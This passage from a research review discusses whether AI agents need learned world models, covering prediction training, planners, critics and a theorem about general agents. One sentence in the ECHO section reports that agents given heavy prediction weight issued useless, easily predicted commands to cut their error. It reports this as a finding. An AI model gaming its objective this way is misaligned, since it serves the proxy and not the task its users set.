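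Comparing plans helped further in some cases. On two-box levels where a careless push makes the puzzle unsolvable, success rose from 22% with single sequences to 60% with two complete plans. On four-box levels of the same kind, it fell slightly, from 27% to 24%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only success. The model learned to simulate one plan first and another only if it predicted that the first would fail. It also simulated alternatives more often at moves where a mistake would be fatal. This fits the three conditions of Bush and colleagues well, since the model forms a plan, predicts its consequences and drops it if they are bad. The planner here is a learned routine instead of a separate program. It didn't emerge from next-step prediction on ordinary records, because the worked examples showed the model how to compare futures.

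### Prospective learning with control

In *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2026) extend supervised learning to agents whose actions affect what they experience, in a world that keeps changing and never resets. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner that minimises its error on past data eventually reaches the best possible policy.

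The test is a simple foraging task in which an agent moves along a row of seven squares. Food appears at two of the squares in turn and then decays, so the agent has to leave for the other square before food appears there. One network learns to predict the reward at any place and time, and another learns to predict the total reward from that point on.

To choose a move, the program lists every possible path up to its horizon. With three options per step and six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 paths. It scores each path by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted total reward after it ends. It then picks a path at random, strongly favoring those with higher scores, takes the first step, and starts again.

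Bai and colleagues call this an exhaustive search and suggest tree search for larger problems. Their agent learned far faster than the standard reinforcement learning methods they tested, some of which also received information about time. But the program already knew which moves were possible and could check every path in a very small world. The agent learns by supervised prediction, and its foresight comes largely from a planner the designers built in.

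## Does predicting the world better make an agent act better?

The foraging agent that Bai and colleagues built used a search routine to choose moves based on its predictions. Most language-model agents have no such routine, but many researchers train them to predict what each action will lead to, expecting this to help them choose better actions. Infants give some reason to doubt this, because they can predict the result of a movement before they are able to use such predictions to choose movements.

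### Training on the wrong outcomes

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training agents on false outcomes. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent issues commands and reads the results to do household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

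The training involved no tasks. The model received a recorded situation and the action taken there, reasoned in writing, and predicted the next observation. It made eight attempts at each example, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers compared three ways of setting the reward:

- **True outcomes.** A prediction earned 1 if its meaning was close enough to what really happened next, and 0 otherwise.
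- **Mismatched outcomes.** The scoring was the same, but the target was a real observation from a different example.
- **Coin flips.** The reward was 1 or 0 at random, whatever the model wrote.

If agents improve because they learn what their actions do, mismatched outcomes should help much less than true ones, and coin flips shouldn't help at all. After training, each agent attempted every task 64 times. In one version of the game, the prompt listed all the actions available at that moment, and in the other it gave only the command format.

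| Training | Correct predictions | Success with listed actions | Success without the list | Tasks solved at least once, with the list | Tasks solved at least once, without the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 56% | 1% |
| True outcomes | 57% | 37.3% | 9.0% | 84% | 53% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27% | 34.6% | 14.5% | 83% | 71% |
| Coin flips | 53% | 30.4% | 14.3% | 87% | 74% |

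Training on mismatched outcomes made the model a much worse predictor but still tripled its success rate when it was given a list of actions. Training on true outcomes raised success by 26 percentage points, compared with 23 for mismatched outcomes and 19 for coin flips. Without the list, the agent trained on true outcomes did worst of the three.

The pattern was similar in ScienceWorld, a harder text game about science experiments. Agents trained with true outcomes made correct predictions 72% of the time, compared with 10% for those trained with mismatched outcomes. But they succeeded in only 1.7% and 1.1% of attempts, respectively, so there was little success to compare. Che and colleagues also tried a different training method in ALFWorld, using a teacher that could see the outcome. The success rate was 29.3% with true outcomes and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

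### What the training changed

Che and colleagues attribute the shared gains to changes in how the agents choose actions. When the agents were given a list of actions, the untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of the same observations and actions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three trained agents. The trained agents also considered more alternatives. Those trained on true outcomes or coin flips proposed an action and then dropped it in about 12% of sampled steps, compared with 6% for the untrained agent. This second finding is less certain because it is based on 300 steps per agent, labelled by another language model, and a review confirmed only 40 of 60 such labels.

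A drop in invalid commands may explain more of the gain. Even with the list, 63% of the untrained agent's steps led to no action because the command was malformed or impossible at that point, compared with 14% to 20% for the three trained agents. An agent that wastes most of its 30 steps will fail at many tasks it could otherwise do. Practice at reasoning and then answering in a required format might reduce these errors whatever the answer contains, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. It's also unclear why random rewards would improve a model.

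Correct outcomes helped somewhat. When the researchers shuffled rewards among the eight attempts, so that a prediction could receive another's score, success with true outcomes fell from 37.3% to 28.4%. With mismatched outcomes, it fell from 34.6% to 31.7%, even though shuffling raised that agent's prediction accuracy by 22 points. Che and colleagues conclude that correct content mainly makes an agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve.

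The main results come from one fairly small model in two text games. The error estimates for task success account for which tasks were chosen but not for variation between training runs, so a three-point gap between two trained agents might disappear if they were retrained. Another test used a related 7-billion-parameter model that browses websites from screenshots. Training it on coin flips raised its success from 11.5% to 12.7%, but the researchers didn't train a version on true outcomes for comparison.

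The most important limit is that prediction served only as a training signal. When the agents acted, they didn't have to predict the consequences of an action or follow any prediction they made. In one example, the agent trained on mismatched outcomes wrote that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple, tried it anyway, and succeeded.

### When true outcomes did help

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, used a similar control and got a different result. They rewarded agents for completing tasks and had them predict the observation after each of their own actions during the same training. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rates in ALFWorld and a simulated online shop, averaged over three training runs.

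| Training | ALFWorld | Online shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true outcomes | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled outcomes | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Here most of the gain depends on pairing each action with its real outcome. The most likely explanation for the difference is how capable the agents were at the start. Che and colleagues' untrained agent could barely issue a valid command, so many kinds of training could help it. Lu and colleagues' agents had already learned to act competently from task reward, which left less room for such general improvements. They also learned from the results of their own current actions, whereas Che and colleagues used records that another model had collected. The two studies differ in other ways too, including model size, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

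How an agent learns to predict also matters. When Lu and colleagues used the standard next-token loss for observations, success in ALFWorld fell to 68.5%, slightly below the result with no prediction. Observations contain unpredictable details, such as product names and random strings, and the standard loss gives those tokens the strongest training signal. If the model gives a token probability p, the strength of the signal is 1 − p. Lu and colleagues instead used a loss for which it is p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the signal from 0.99 to about 0.01, so tokens the model can't predict have little effect on training.

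*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the next observation word for word reduced its success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. Rewarding predictions that were close in meaning, the method that Che and colleagues later examined, raised success to 32.6%. Adding task-reward training afterward brought it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task-reward training alone. The experiment had no control whose first stage used mismatched outcomes, so some of that 7-point advantage may not come from learning the environment. Adding that control would settle this.

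Prediction may teach a model which details of a situation matter, while task reward teaches it what to do about them. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that prediction training and task-reward training made to a network's weights. The two stages drew on much the same input features but altered different outputs. With the full task-reward change, the agent succeeded in 87% of tasks of the kind it had trained on. Success was 84% when the researchers kept only the part of that change that read from the prediction stage's 500 main input directions, and 60% when they kept only the part that wrote to its 500 main output directions. A model trained on mismatched outcomes might show the same pattern, but the study didn't include one.

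### Better at acting, no better at predicting

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Training them to predict the terminal's output as well as to earn task reward roughly doubled the success rate on a hard public benchmark for two starting models, from 2.7% to 5.2% and from 5.2% to 10.8%. A third model, which had already learned from expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. This study also had no mismatched control.

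When Shrivastava and colleagues trained one model on task reward alone, its success on held-out tasks rose from 34% to 55%, while its ability to predict terminal output barely changed. An agent can therefore become much better at acting without becoming better at predicting. They also continued training their best 8-billion-parameter model on prediction alone. At the best stage of this training, success had risen by 4 to 10 points on three sets of tasks and fallen by 4 on another. They suspect that prediction helps most where the output directly indicates the next action, as a program's error message often does.

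Giving prediction too much weight led some agents to issue useless commands whose output was easy to predict. An agent that chooses its own actions can reduce its prediction errors by making its surroundings more predictable, which may work against its task.

### Agents that consult their predictions

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used predictions directly to choose its actions. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions, and a second model predicted the observation after each one. A critic, a network trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, scored the predicted observations, and the agent took the action with the highest score.

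| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic, with an untrained predictor | 61.7% |
| Critic, with a trained predictor | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the real next observations | 70.4% |

Better predictions were associated with better actions in this system. The system has a planner, but it simulates only one step and relies on the critic for later steps. Gao and colleagues then trained the agent to prefer the actions this planner had favoured. Acting without the predictor or the critic, the agent improved from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training on majority-vote choices had no effect. As with Leela's network, the policy could gain some of the benefit of a planner's comparisons through training.

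Even for an agent with a planner, average prediction error can be a poor guide to how well the agent will act. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) found that errors in the parts of the state that affect a decision predict planning success better than total error does. An agent looking for a way out of a room, for example, needs accurate predictions about the doors more than about the wallpaper. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) applied a similar idea to training. It had language agents state what they understood and what they were unsure about, then used those statements to build training targets. These targets helped the agents more than plain next observations did.

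*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model that differed sevenfold in one-step prediction error. When goals were distant, agents that planned with the two most accurate versions did worse than an agent acting at random. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, so their accuracy may not explain the result.

### A model that nobody trained to predict

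An agent can also acquire a predictive model without any training on prediction. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, hid most real observations from their agents. At each step, the agent saw the real observation with probability p, and otherwise saw the output of an internal network. This network received the previous observation, real or generated, and the previous action. Training adjusted both the network and the policy to increase reward, and never compared the network's output with the real observation.

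In one task, the agent moved a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. It usually succeeded when it saw only 10% of the observations, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To find out what the agent's internal network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside that network and then tried them on the real task. Some of these policies could swing up the pole and balance it briefly when the network came from agents that saw about 3% to 5% of observations. Agents that could see most of the time didn't need the internal network, and it never learned to predict.

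The resulting models were partial and sometimes wrong. In one simulated world, the pole came to rest at a tilt. In a game where the agent moved around a grid collecting apples and avoiding fires, a typical network predicted the next view well only for moves down and to the right. A car-racing network predicted upcoming bends but tended to leave out the car's forward motion. These faults did little harm, because the agents either did not need the missing knowledge or could correct themselves at the next real observation.

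A model can be very wrong and still useful, as a simpler case shows. Freeman and colleagues chose random numbers to describe the motion of an almost upright pole, designed a controller for a pole that moved that way, and found that this controller often balanced the real one.

The experimental design encouraged prediction. A separate network's output took the place of an observation, and most of the policies were kept small so that they couldn't easily learn to use output that encoded information in some arbitrary way. On the grid, a more flexible internal network produced output that didn't look like a forecast, yet the agent did almost as well. The experiments show that reward can produce prediction when an agent needs to fill gaps in what it sees, but the form that prediction takes depends heavily on the design.

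### What a general agent has to contain

Each of those agents had a single task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough different goals must contain a transition model, even if it learned without one.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the fridge, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

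Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose error has this limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals with up to 51 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. So even an unreliable agent must contain a fairly accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can be large compared with their probability.

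The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose someone wants to know how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The agent chooses between two results for 50 pushes, at most k openings or more than k, and its first action shows its choice. It succeeds if the result it chose occurs. If it switches from choosing "more than k" to choosing "at most k" as k passes 15, the door must open about 30% of the time. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less exact.

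Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not contain any information that narrows down the transition probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, an agent choosing between an action that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time should pick the first, and it should make the same choice if the figures are 20% and 10%.

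The researchers also recovered models from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. The models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

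Richens and colleagues say the theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, so it doesn't show that the agent plans. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without generating or comparing anything. The theorem also concerns only what the finished agent can do, so the agent need not have learned by prediction.

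### Is prediction necessary or sufficient?

An agent can learn good control from reward alone, without explicit training on prediction. Whether it needs predictive knowledge depends on how many different things it must do. The walker who holds a target's bearing constant has one goal and doesn't need a transition model. An agent that can pursue many long goals must encode a transition model, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

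Accurate prediction isn't sufficient either, because something has to connect the predictions to the choice of action. A critic and a planner do this in the system of Gao and colleagues, and task reward probably does it in the agents of Lu and colleagues. Conditioning on an outcome can also connect them, but it can select a bad gamble even when every prediction is correct. The experiment by Che and colleagues shows that if an agent performs better after being trained only to predict, this is weak evidence of foresight unless a similar agent trained on the wrong outcomes does clearly worse.
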